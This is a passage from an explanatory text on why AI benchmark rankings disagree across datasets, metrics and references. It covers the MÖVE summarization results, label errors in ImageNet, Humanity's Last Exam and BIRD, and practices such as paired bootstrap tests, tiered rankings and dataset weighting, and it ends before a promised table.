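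Spearman's ρ between the model rankings was 0.75 to 0.83 for most pairs of datasets, but only 0.46 between the court decisions and the ministry publications. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two datasets but 27th on the court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to fourth on three datasets but 24th on the court decisions.

Reference length alone can't explain the low correlation of 0.46 between the court and ministry datasets. They have the shortest references, so if length determined the rankings, they should agree best. The choice of documents is also an unlikely cause, because these are the two largest datasets. Llama's fall accounts for only about 8% of the squared rank differences, so it isn't enough to explain the low correlation either.

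Each dataset may be unusual in its own way. Suppose the court and ministry rankings each have a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking on EU laws, and differ from it for unrelated reasons. Their correlation with each other would then be about 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. With 39 models, a correlation of 0.46 isn't clearly different from 0.56.

The court decisions are probably unusual because of the headnote, a short statement of why a decision matters in law. Dalerci and colleagues asked for one in a single line of instructions. *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), which introduced the Swiss dataset, instead told models to write in the professional style of the court's headnotes and to set out the considerations that made the decision important. It also showed the commercial models and DeepSeek R1 a real headnote. A model that summarizes well but doesn't know the convention would do badly with the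 shorter instructions. This fits Llama, which did well on all three other datasets, including the ministry publications. Rerunning the 39 models with the fuller instructions would show whether Llama and Mistral Small recover.

The ministry publications are unusual for other reasons. Their references come from web pages and received only spot checks, and the source is on average 274 times as long as the reference. Because a summary must leave out so much, two good summaries of the same report can cover different points, and a model's score depends partly on whether its summary happens to cover the same points as the reference. Some reports also exceed some models' input limits. The average score was lower on this dataset (0.625) than on any of the other three, including the court decisions (0.688), but that alone doesn't show that compression changed the models' ranking.

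The instructions could account for some of the disagreement, because they differed for every dataset. Dalerci and colleagues tested 15 of the models on the EU laws with three sets of instructions, from generic to very specific, keeping the documents and references the same. The average τ between the rankings was 0.68, so about 16% of pairs of models changed order. Most of the large moves were among mid-ranked models with similar scores. A ρ of 0.75 to 0.83 corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.55 to 0.64, so different instructions might explain much of the ordinary disagreement between the datasets. The comparison is rough because it involves different sets of models.

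Dalerci and colleagues estimated the precision of each model's average score by repeatedly resampling the documents. The typical 95% confidence interval was 0.015 wide, while the models' scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.780, clearly ahead of every other model. Only 7 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking had non-overlapping intervals, so most small differences in rank mean little. These intervals apply to scores averaged over all four datasets and don't measure the precision of a correlation between two datasets.

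The choice of datasets still mattered after averaging. Without the government documents and ministry publications, 12 of the 39 models would have moved by at least five places, and three would have dropped out of the top ten. The rankings with and without them had a ρ of 0.91, partly because both include the EU laws and the court decisions.

### Verbosity and the choice of metric

In the MÖVE results, a verbose model can also rank high on one metric and low on another. GPT-OSS 120B came second on the factual-claims measure but 29th on BERTScore. Mistral Large 3 came first on factual claims and 16th on BERTScore. Across the models, the ratio of output length to reference length had a correlation of −0.37 with BERTScore and almost no correlation with the factual-claims score.

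Extra words lower BERTScore's precision. But when the judge scores factual claims, it first reduces the output and the reference to lists of claims. Dalerci and colleagues found that it condensed long outputs into about as many claims as short ones, which removed most of the padding before scoring. Six of the 39 models wrote more than three times as much as the references on average, and the two metrics disagreed only on those six.

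Neither metric is right for every reader. A civil servant who asked for a short overview would reasonably mark down one three times too long, while someone who only wanted the facts might not mind. The ranking by factual claims also depends on the judge. When three language models scored the same 200 summaries on this measure, the average ρ between their scores was only 0.54.

A fixed correction for each model's verbosity wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can be concise on one task and long-winded on another. In MÖVE's question-answering test, Mistral Large 2.1 wrote slightly less than the reference answers. When Dalerci and colleagues asked for a short list of keywords, it wrote 21 times as much as the references and ranked 28th. On that task, length correlated at −0.88 with the overall score, partly because one of the two metrics explicitly penalized excess words.

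## Annotation quality and the number of references

References can distort a ranking even if their style suits every system equally. A reference may be wrong, such as the label "passenger car" on a photograph of a school bus. It may contain facts missing from the source document, so no accurate summary can match it fully. Or it may be one of many good answers, so a system loses points for giving a different one.

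Each of these faults lowers scores, but it changes the order of the systems only if it costs some of them more than others.

### How wrong labels change a lead

Suppose a share e of the test items have wrong labels. On those items, let c be the share that a system gets right by the corrected labels, and q the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the original label. The other items count the same before and after the correction, so correcting the labels changes system A's lead over system B by

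e × [(c_A − c_B) − (q_A − q_B)]

Suppose system A is right on 80% of all items and system B on 78%, and 10% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard items. If neither system repeats a wrong label, they score 72.0 and 70.2. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but the order stays the same. If B repeats a fifth of the wrong labels and A repeats none, B scores 72.2 and moves ahead. B could learn to repeat these errors if the same people labelled its training data.

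The expression in square brackets can't exceed 2, so correcting 3% of the labels can change a lead by at most 6 points. If half the labels are wrong, correcting them could in principle reverse any lead.

### Wrong labels in image datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels had a low probability under a trained model. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, or only a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

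In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images and agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of them. Correcting these labels left the ranking of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged, but on the 1,428 images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks had learned the systematic mistakes in ImageNet's labels.

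They then removed correctly labelled images at random to see when such errors would matter for the whole test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the mislabelled images made up 9% of the set, up from 2.9%. By their formula, that meant discarding about 69% of the correctly labelled images. The reversal doesn't occur on ImageNet as it stands, but it could on noisier datasets.

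The method used to find the errors may exaggerate the effect. It used a ResNet-50's predictions both to flag images and to propose replacement labels, so networks that make similar predictions have an advantage on these images. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, the smaller VGG-11 also beat VGG-19 on the corrected images, but there were only 18 of them, and a VGG network had flagged them.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had a group of models propose labels for each image and asked five people which ones applied. A classifier's answer counted as right if it matched any accepted label.

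Progress looked slower on the new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it corresponded to only 0.51. NoisyStudent's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01, or about five images. Yet the order of the models barely changed. Of the 406 pairs among the 29 individual models that Beyer and colleagues list, only two changed order, and the models in each of those pairs were less than half a point apart on both sets of labels.

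The gaps probably shrank because the stronger models had learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time.

The new labels may have their own bias. BiT-L was one of the six models that proposed labels for the full dataset and NoisyStudent was not, so the raters always considered BiT-L's first choice but may not have seen some of NoisyStudent's. In a check against experts' labels, the six models' proposals covered 97% of the valid labels. The missing 3% could account for part of a change as small as 0.8 points.

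When developers keep only the items that existing models get wrong, as ReCoRD's developers did with SAN, they also collect mislabelled items, because a correct answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all ImageNet images. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built by such filtering, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label.

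Even on these images, correction changed the order only a little. Across 103 classifiers, the original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so about 3.5% of pairs swapped, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. After correction, the best model was marked right on 26% of the images it had originally failed and marked wrong on 13% of those it had passed, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifiers range from old networks to recent ones, which makes a high τ more likely.

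There is also no single set of correct labels. Guo's 11.1% comes from a newer relabelling of ImageNet, and the labels of Beyer and colleagues would give 15.7%. For 86% of the images, the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right.

### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions, and the experts accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table gives the accuracy of seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer the experts changed.

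| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 (1) | 48.2 (1) | 19.0 (2) | 48.9 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 (2) | 46.8 (2) | 20.0 (1) | 50.2 (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 (3) | 43.3 (3) | 14.4 (3) | 52.5 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 (4=) | 38.8 (4) | 14.2 (4=) | 48.2 (5) |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 (4=) | 38.2 (5) | 14.2 (4=) | 48.5 (4) |
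| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 (6) | 36.4 (6) | 7.9 (7) | 47.5 (6) |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 (7) | 29.0 (7) | 8.3 (6) | 43.1 (7) |

The gains on all questions are about a quarter of the gains on the changed ones, so roughly one question in four had an error that affected scoring. The errors had mostly affected all the models alike. Every model gained between 8 and 12 points overall, and the correction broke one tie but didn't reverse the order of any two models.

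However, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and Gemini 3 Pro gained 30, which cut Gemini's overall lead from 7.1 points to 4.9. A change of that size would have reversed a lead of 2 points. Part of the difference in gains may come from the correction process, because the experts consulted language models' answers when finding and repairing errors.

Correction had a much larger effect on BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether systems can turn plain-English questions into SQL database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited a 498-question subset and found errors in 52.8% of the questions. It then drew 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 with errors, and ran 16 systems on both versions.

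The system CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The original leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh, and the runner-up, OpenSearch-SQL, fell to eleventh. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was only 0.32.

Some systems made the same mistakes as the annotators. Several of BIRD's reference queries count rows where they should count distinct things, so a patient who took a test twice counts as two patients. CHESS originally lost credit on five questions because it counted correctly. SFT CodeS-15B made the annotators' mistake on two of those questions and lost credit for them after the reference queries were corrected. Its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

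The choice of 100 questions doesn't explain the reshuffle well. When scored against the original answers, the systems ranked similarly on these questions and on the full development set (ρ = 0.85). But with 16 systems, a ρ of 0.32 is imprecise (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 0.7). Chance variation between runs may also have contributed to the reshuffle. CHESS gained a net 22 points on the corrected questions, but its overall score rose by only 19, so it must have done worse on questions whose annotations had not changed.

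The corrected ranking also depends on what the annotators correct. Jin and Zhu report that the full correction changed the wording of 19 questions and the background notes of 17, as well as many reference queries. When annotators corrected only the queries, the resulting ranking correlated only moderately with the ranking after the full correction (ρ = 0.59). A system that handles ambiguous questions well may lose its advantage when annotators remove the ambiguity.

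Correcting only some of the errors can favour a particular system. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This finds errors efficiently, but that system can't lose points from the corrections, whereas a rival that had matched a wrong reference answer can. The corrected scores may therefore overstate the first system's performance relative to its rivals.

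Shared annotation errors can also make two datasets agree on a wrong ranking. *SALUS* (2026), which estimates that 37% of BIRD's development set contains errors, compared the top 30 systems' rankings on that set and on BIRD's hidden test set. Even systems whose scores were too close to separate reliably kept their order more often than expected. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of error, so the same systems gain points on both by repeating them. This can't be checked without the hidden answers, but agreement between two datasets from the same annotators is weaker evidence of a correct ranking than it appears.

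### References with facts that the article doesn't contain

In summarization, unsupported references often result from how the data was collected. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC news article as the reference summary for the rest of the article. A fact that appears only in the opening sentence is therefore in the reference but not in the text that systems receive.

Suppose the reference summary is an article's first sentence, "A teacher has died in a fall on Ben Nevis", and the rest of the article, which the systems summarise, mentions neither the job nor the mountain. An accurate system can write only "A climber has died in a fall", which has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.71. Another system that guesses the missing details and writes "A teacher has died in a fall on Snowdon" scores 0.84 and ranks higher, although it got the job right only by luck and the mountain wrong.

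In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate summaries of 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three people judged whether the article supported each summary and rated the summary's relevance from 1 to 5. The systems evaluated included Pegasus and BRIO, which were trained on each dataset's references, and Instruct Davinci, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The researchers tested Instruct Davinci with and without five example summaries from the dataset.

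| Summaries | Supported, CNN/DailyMail | Supported, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 84% | 37% | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 97% | 57% | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 94% | 58% | 3.89 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 99% | 97% | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 98% | 77% | 4.33 |

On XSum, the raters judged only 37% of the references to be supported. Models also seem to learn from these references to write unsupported summaries. After Instruct Davinci saw five of them, the share of its summaries that were supported fell from 97% to 77%. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are better, five examples made almost no difference.

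Poor references also weaken the link between metrics and human judgment. Zhang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems with the raters' rankings. On CNN/DailyMail, τ was 0.54 for faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary) and 0.72 for relevance. On XSum, it was −0.27 for faithfulness and 0.30 for relevance. A τ of −0.27 means that ROUGE-L and the raters ordered about 64% of system pairs differently. But with 17 systems, two unrelated rankings would give a τ at least this far from zero about 13% of the time, so it is safer to conclude that ROUGE-L gave no useful information about faithfulness on XSum than that it ranked the systems backwards.

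Metrics that give credit for similar meaning did not solve the problem, because they still reward similarity to the reference even when the reference is bad. On XSum, BERTScore had a τ of −0.23 with faithfulness, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, had −0.08. Metric scores tended to agree with human ratings on the qualities that the references had. On coherence, for example, where the raters gave XSum's references 4.13 out of 5, ROUGE-L had a τ of 0.71.

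The researchers then paid freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset. Raters judged 93% of a sample of these new summaries to be supported. With the new summaries as references for XSum, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness became much more positive. This test is like editing one property of a dataset, except that it changed several at once. The new references were about 50 words long instead of a sentence, and each article had three. The writers had also seen the opening sentence that XSum removes.

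*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) suggests having large language models write the references, which is faster and cheaper than hiring writers. This could remove unsupported facts from the references, but the ranking might favour systems that write like the model that wrote them.

### One good reference among many

Two good summaries of the same article can share few words. Zhang and colleagues asked six people to choose between summaries written by freelance writers and by Instruct Davinci. Overall, the six preferred the two about equally, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs. Their agreement score was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on which of two summaries is better, there is little reason to treat either as the only right answer.

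*References Matter*, by Casola, Liu and colleagues, measures how much the choice matters. It uses three datasets with several human-written summaries per document:

- SummEval has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original bullet points and ten summaries by crowdworkers. The researchers scored 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 and four large language models on it.
- GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, with five summaries each. Here they scored only the four language models.
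- The DUC 2004 data come from the contest's headline task, with 489 single news articles and mostly four summaries each, none longer than 75 characters. Again there were four systems.

The researchers first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. On SummEval, the best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average. The outputs of the 20 systems, most of which are well behind today's models, differed by less than 20 points.

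That comparison is only rough. The metric had one fewer reference when it scored a human summary. The human summaries also include CNN/DailyMail's original bullet points, which are often poor, and a single bad summary can considerably widen the range for an article. With the ten crowdworkers' summaries as references, the bullet points scored lower than nearly every system's output on metrics that count shared words.

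To test the effect on rankings, the researchers picked one human summary at random for each document and ranked all the systems by their scores against these references. They repeated this 100 times and compared every pair of rankings. The documents, outputs and metric stayed the same, so only the references could change the order. The table gives the average τ across these pairs. METEOR is a word-matching metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

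| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC 2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With ROUGE-1 on SummEval, about a quarter of system pairs changed order between one random set of references and another. In the worst case, τ was −0.06, so two equally valid sets of references gave unrelated rankings. BERTScore and BLEURT were more stable, presumably because they depend less on exact wording.

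ROUGE was more stable with more references. It can combine them by averaging the scores or taking the highest one. With the highest score, ROUGE needed between five and ten references on SummEval to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging worked better, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore with the same number.

The results on the other two datasets are harder to interpret because, with only four systems, a single swap lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. BERTScore has a low τ on GUMSum because its scores for the four models are so close (90.17 to 90.40 with all the references) that almost any change in the references can reorder them.

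Casola and colleagues suspect that rankings were stable on DUC 2004 because the summaries had to be so short. The gaps between the models' scores may matter as much. With all references, the models' ROUGE-1 scores on DUC 2004 were 37.4, 42.1, 45.7 and 47.7, far enough apart over 489 articles for the ranking to hold when the references change. But on BERTScore, two models scored about 89.9 and the other two about 91.2. If the order within each pair were random and the order between the pairs fixed, the expected τ would be 0.67, close to the observed 0.71.

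The effect of changing references, like other chance variation, shrinks as the number of documents grows. A large dataset with one reference per document can therefore give a stable ranking if the references vary independently. If they all share a pattern, such as copying the article's wording or including facts from a sentence missing from the article, adding documents won't remove its effect.

A stable metric isn't necessarily accurate. A metric that only counted the words in each summary would rank systems the same way with any references. BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval with one reference, but it generally agreed less with human ratings of individual summaries than ROUGE did. It overtook ROUGE only with more references.

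These results mean that rankings can change within one dataset when only the references change. Two datasets might therefore rank systems differently even if their documents are equally hard and cover the same subjects. If both have about 100 documents with one reference each, and the systems are as close as those on SummEval, changing the references alone would produce a ROUGE-1 τ of 0.5 between their rankings, so that value would not be evidence that the systems suit one set of documents better than the other.

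## Measurement practice that makes rankings more dependable

Different systems do better on different material, so no measurement practice can make one ranking hold everywhere. Good practice can remove ranking reversals caused by chance, faulty references or unequal treatment, and help users see which of the remaining reversals are relevant to them. The table gives an eight-step procedure.

| Step | Cause of mismatch | Main cost |
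|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the ranking is for | Use of a ranking on unsuitable material | Planning time |
| 2. Choose datasets that vary the relevant properties | Properties that always occur together | Finding or building datasets |
| 3. Publish those properties | Hidden differences between datasets | A little computation |
| 4. Include simple baselines | Position bias and limits on copying | Almost nothing |
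| 5. Fix the prompts and output length | Unequal instructions and verbosity | Some systems may not show their best |
| 6. Use several references or human judgment | Faulty references and unsuitable metrics | Pay for writers and raters |
| 7. Compare systems on the same inputs, with intervals | Chance reversals | Larger test sets and repeated runs |
| 8. Report tiers and the results for each dataset | Averages that hide reversals | No single winner to announce |

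### Stating the use and choosing datasets

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step method from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from the scores, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

Suppose a hotel chain wants to use a news ranking to choose a system for summarizing guest reviews. It would have to assume that systems trained on news also work on reviews. The Opinosis results are evidence against this assumption, since the neural systems trained on news took the last four places. The chain should treat the ranking as a guide to news only and test the systems on reviews.

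Existing benchmarks may contain suitable test items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) introduces a tool that searches many benchmarks for items matching a described use, so that a user can check how well the benchmarks cover that use and which groups of items reverse the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sorts 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks into detailed categories, from which evaluators can assemble their own test sets. The items are in ten languages, but mainly English and Korean, so they will help users testing in those two languages much more than others.

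The datasets should vary the properties that might affect rankings, preferably one at a time. For example, four datasets could cover every combination of source texts with important content early or late and references that copy or reword that content. Where a combination doesn't exist, researchers can sometimes create it by shuffling sentences or commissioning new references, though an edited dataset is a less realistic test.

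Dey and colleagues recommend that every new multi-document dataset come with its Pyramid and Inverse-Pyramid scores, and treat measures such as overlap and new wording as less essential. But the position of important content and the wording of references affect rankings most clearly, so developers should also publish measures of both, along with source and reference lengths. A program can compute most of this from the dataset. The report should also describe the systems' training data, because a system trained on similar material has an advantage that the dataset's properties don't show.

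### Baselines, prompts and length

Three baselines help to interpret a summarization ranking:

- The opening sentences show how much a system could score by position alone.
- Random sentences show how much it could score without choosing content at all.
- The best possible extract, chosen with access to the reference, shows the most that copying whole sentences could achieve.

The best possible extract is a fair yardstick for systems only if it obeys the same length limit. Dey and colleagues report a best possible ROUGE-1 of 94.01 on DUC, so the leading system's 37.31 seems to be only 40% of the maximum. Zopf and colleagues put the maximum at about 40.4 on 2004 DUC data, and 37.31 is 92% of that. The two studies may have used different ROUGE settings, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the higher figure has no comparable length limit, and a long enough extract will contain nearly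 every word of the reference.

Every system should also receive the same instructions and length limit. In the MÖVE tests on German documents, changing only the instructions reordered about 16% of model pairs. But a fixed prompt may suit one model better than others, so it is safer to choose several prompts in advance and report how much the ranking varies between them. Researchers should also report actual output lengths, because outputs don't always stay within the limit. When the aim is to choose a model for further training, researchers can also make the comparison more equal by giving every model the same training before the test.

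*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recommends limiting how much effort researchers may spend tuning a system's settings. Otherwise a new method can beat an older one only because its developers had more computing power to tune it.

### Checking the metric on each dataset

A metric that agrees with human judgment on one dataset may not do so on another. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested this with 25 neural systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They broke each reference summary into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and four crowdworkers judged which of them each system's summary contained. They compared the metrics' scores for each system with the human scores, and did the same with existing human judgments from the 2008 and 2009 TAC contests.

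On TAC, the best metrics were MoverScore, which compares word embeddings, and JS-2, which compares how often pairs of neighbouring words occur. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 did best overall, and MoverScore and JS-2 had a correlation of only about 0.1 with human scores for extractive systems. Someone who chose a metric from the TAC results would have ranked those extractive systems in an order almost unrelated to human judgment.

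Differences between the systems, as well as between the datasets, may explain this change. TAC has groups of documents, several references per topic and systems from 2008 and 2009, while CNN/DailyMail has single articles, one reference for each and much newer systems. Whichever difference mattered, researchers need to check a metric again when the dataset or the kind of system changes.

The check should focus on the systems users are choosing between. When Bhandari and colleagues kept only the best systems from the mixed group of extractive and abstractive ones, every metric's agreement with human scores weakened. A metric that reliably separates good systems from bad ones may still be unable to rank the good ones.

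The test of a metric against human scores should also match the way people will use the metric. Among the extractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, MoverScore's correlation with human scores was 0.74 for comparing summaries of the same article, but only 0.05 for comparing the systems' average scores. This may be because the systems' averages were close together even though their summaries of a given article differed a lot. A metric that helps people pick the best of several summaries can therefore be useless for ranking the systems that wrote them.

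Human checks of this size are affordable. Bhandari and colleagues paid $0.20 for judging each abstractive summary and $0.15 for each extractive one. If each of the four workers per summary received that rate, the 10,000 judgments cost about $1,780 before any platform fees. The researchers also had to write out the facts themselves and discarded nearly a quarter of the judgments because some workers often disagreed with the majority.

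These judgments still depend on a single reference per article. Raters give a summary no credit for an important fact that the reference omits, and they don't penalize it for inventing something. If the references are poor, raters should judge summaries against the source article instead. If there are several good references per article, repeating the ranking with different random selections of them shows whether the ranking depends on the references' wording.

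### Same inputs, intervals and tiers

Systems should summarize the same inputs so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Fabbri and colleagues made this easier for CNN/DailyMail by publishing summaries from many systems in a common format, along with scoring software. Anyone can rescore those summaries with a new metric without running the systems again.

To test whether one system beat another on their 100 articles, Bhandari and colleagues used the paired bootstrap:

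1. Draw 100 articles at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Average both systems' scores on the drawn articles.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each system leads.

A lead counted as real only if it held with 95% confidence. Unlike the simple interval formula, this method doesn't require average scores to follow a normal distribution, but it does require the 100 articles to resemble the ones a user will have. It therefore can't show whether a lead would hold on another dataset.

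Language models can also give different answers each time they run. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that only 33.4% of the programming-benchmark evaluations it examined had been repeated. Running a test three times takes three times as much computation, but without repeats, evaluators can't tell how much of a small lead comes from variation between runs.

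With many systems, some pairs will appear to differ by chance. Twenty-five systems make 300 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about 15 pairs would test as significantly different at the 5% level. Corrections such as Holm's limit these false positives, but they make it harder to separate close competitors.

Reporting tiers is more accurate than reporting exact places. *STRABLE* uses bars in its rankings to connect methods that do not differ significantly. When these groups overlap, a range of places for each system is better than a forced division into tiers. Suppose systems A, B and C score 40, 39 and 38, and a gap must exceed 1.5 points to count. A beats C, but neither is clearly different from B, so A is first or second, B could be anywhere from first to third, and C is second or third.

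### Why an average does not settle the order

Researchers often combine results from several datasets into one average, but the choice of datasets and averaging method can determine which system ranks first. The table gives the average ROUGE-1 scores and average rank for five of the eight systems that Dey and colleagues tested, with each system's place among all eight in brackets.

| System | Mean of DUC, TAC, Multi-News and CQASumm | Mean with Opinosis added | Geometric mean of all five | Mean rank on all five |
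|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-MMR | 38.49 (1) | 34.75 (1) | 33.66 (3) | 3.0 (1) |
| LexRank | 34.79 (4) | 34.51 (2) | 34.45 (1) | 3.4 (2) |
| TextRank | 36.38 (2) | 34.50 (3) | 33.90 (2) | 4.8 (5) |
| Hi-MAP | 34.99 (3) | 31.60 (6) | 30.36 (6) | 4.6 (3=) |
| CopyTransformer | 33.44 (6) | 30.85 (8) | 29.97 (8) | 4.6 (3=) |

Averaged over four datasets, PG-MMR leads TextRank by 2.1 points. Adding Opinosis cuts its lead to 0.24 points and moves LexRank from fourth to second. PG-MMR's scores on DUC and TAC also come from the version that used the reference summaries. With the ordinary version's scores, its mean over all five datasets would be 34.19, behind both LexRank and TextRank.

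The ordinary mean gives the most influence to the datasets where scores differ most. The gap between the best and worst systems is 15.4 points on Opinosis but 6.4 on Multi-News. Dehghani and colleagues describe an extreme case from video games, where a few games can dominate the mean because programs score far above humans on them.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. It penalizes a very low score more heavily, so PG-MMR falls to third because of its 19.80 on Opinosis, and LexRank ranks first.

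Mean rank gives every dataset equal influence but ignores the size of the gaps between scores. CopyTransformer rises from last place to joint third, partly because it gets full credit for beating Hi-MAP by 0.10 points on Multi-News. Mean rank also depends on which other systems are compared. Without Hi-MAP and ICSISumm, TextRank would overtake CopyTransformer, with a mean rank of 3.6 against 3.8, even though neither system's scores had changed. Dehghani and colleagues mention a variant that gives the same rank to systems whose accuracy falls within the same one-point band, which removes some of the credit for tiny leads.

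The choice of tasks can greatly affect a ranking. One analysis used the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders of the top three. Most of the models were variations on the transformer, so many probably had similar scores, and some of these changes may be due to chance.

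In the Long Range Arena, which compares efficient transformers on long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't win any of the five tasks that the analysis lists separately. A high average reflects good all-round performance, which suits someone with varied work, but someone with only one kind of task would do better with a model that specializes in it.

Weighting the datasets by intended use makes this choice explicit. Suppose reviews make up some share of a company's documents, and the other four datasets represent the rest equally. By Dey and colleagues' figures, PG-MMR has the higher weighted mean if that share is below 21%, and LexRank does if it is above. The ordinary mean gives Opinosis, the review dataset, a weight of 20%, just below that threshold. People should set the weights before they see the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find weights that favour a preferred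 system.

Another option is to learn the weights from data. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, weighted each question in five benchmarks so that the scores of smaller models matched a target ranking by helpfulness. They then used these weights to rank held-out models with at least 70 billion parameters. Spearman's ρ with the target ranking was 0.71, compared with 0.15 for the unweighted benchmarks and 0.49 for the single best task.

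The target ranking came from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, not from users. With a different reward model for helpfulness, ρ rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, far more than summarization researchers usually have. Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but they chose those 20 using information that someone applying the method wouldn't have beforehand.

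### How many datasets are enough

The number of datasets needed to compare two systems dependably depends on how much the gap between them varies from one dataset to the next. PG-MMR's lead over LexRank ranges from +7.34 points on TAC to −13.61 on Opinosis, with a standard deviation of 8.1. If the five datasets were a random sample of summarization tasks, the 95% interval around the average lead of 0.24 would be about ±10 points. Narrowing it to ±2 would take roughly 63 datasets.

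*STRABLE* suggests a similar scale for tables containing text. It reports an average τ of about 0.86 between rankings from two sets of 54 tables, and estimates about 0.90 for two sets of 108. Doubling the number of tables helps, but closely matched systems would still swap places.

Datasets that rank systems in nearly the same way provide partly redundant information. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) examined MTEB, a large benchmark for models that turn text into vectors. Its nine English datasets for grouping similar texts fell into four clusters based on how similar the models' scores on them were, and one cluster contained five of the datasets. A simple average across the nine datasets gives that cluster 56% of the weight, whereas weighting the four clusters equally would give it 25%.

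Gjorgjevikj and colleagues repeated the rankings with one random dataset from each cluster and with 15 methods of combining scores. Only a few models stayed near the top across tasks, datasets and methods. These models are a safer choice than a model that leads under a single method, even if they don't come first every time.

Running every system on every dataset is expensive, so researchers have looked for small subsets that preserve the full ranking. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compared several ways of choosing them. One is farthest-first selection, which describes each dataset by a list of measured properties and works as follows:

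1. Start with the dataset that differs most from the average.
2. For each remaining dataset, measure its distance to the nearest one already chosen.
3. Add the dataset for which this distance is greatest, and repeat.

The table shows how many datasets a typical selection method needed to reach a ρ of at least 0.90 with the full ranking. For the last column, the lower end of the 95% interval had to reach 0.90, not just the average.

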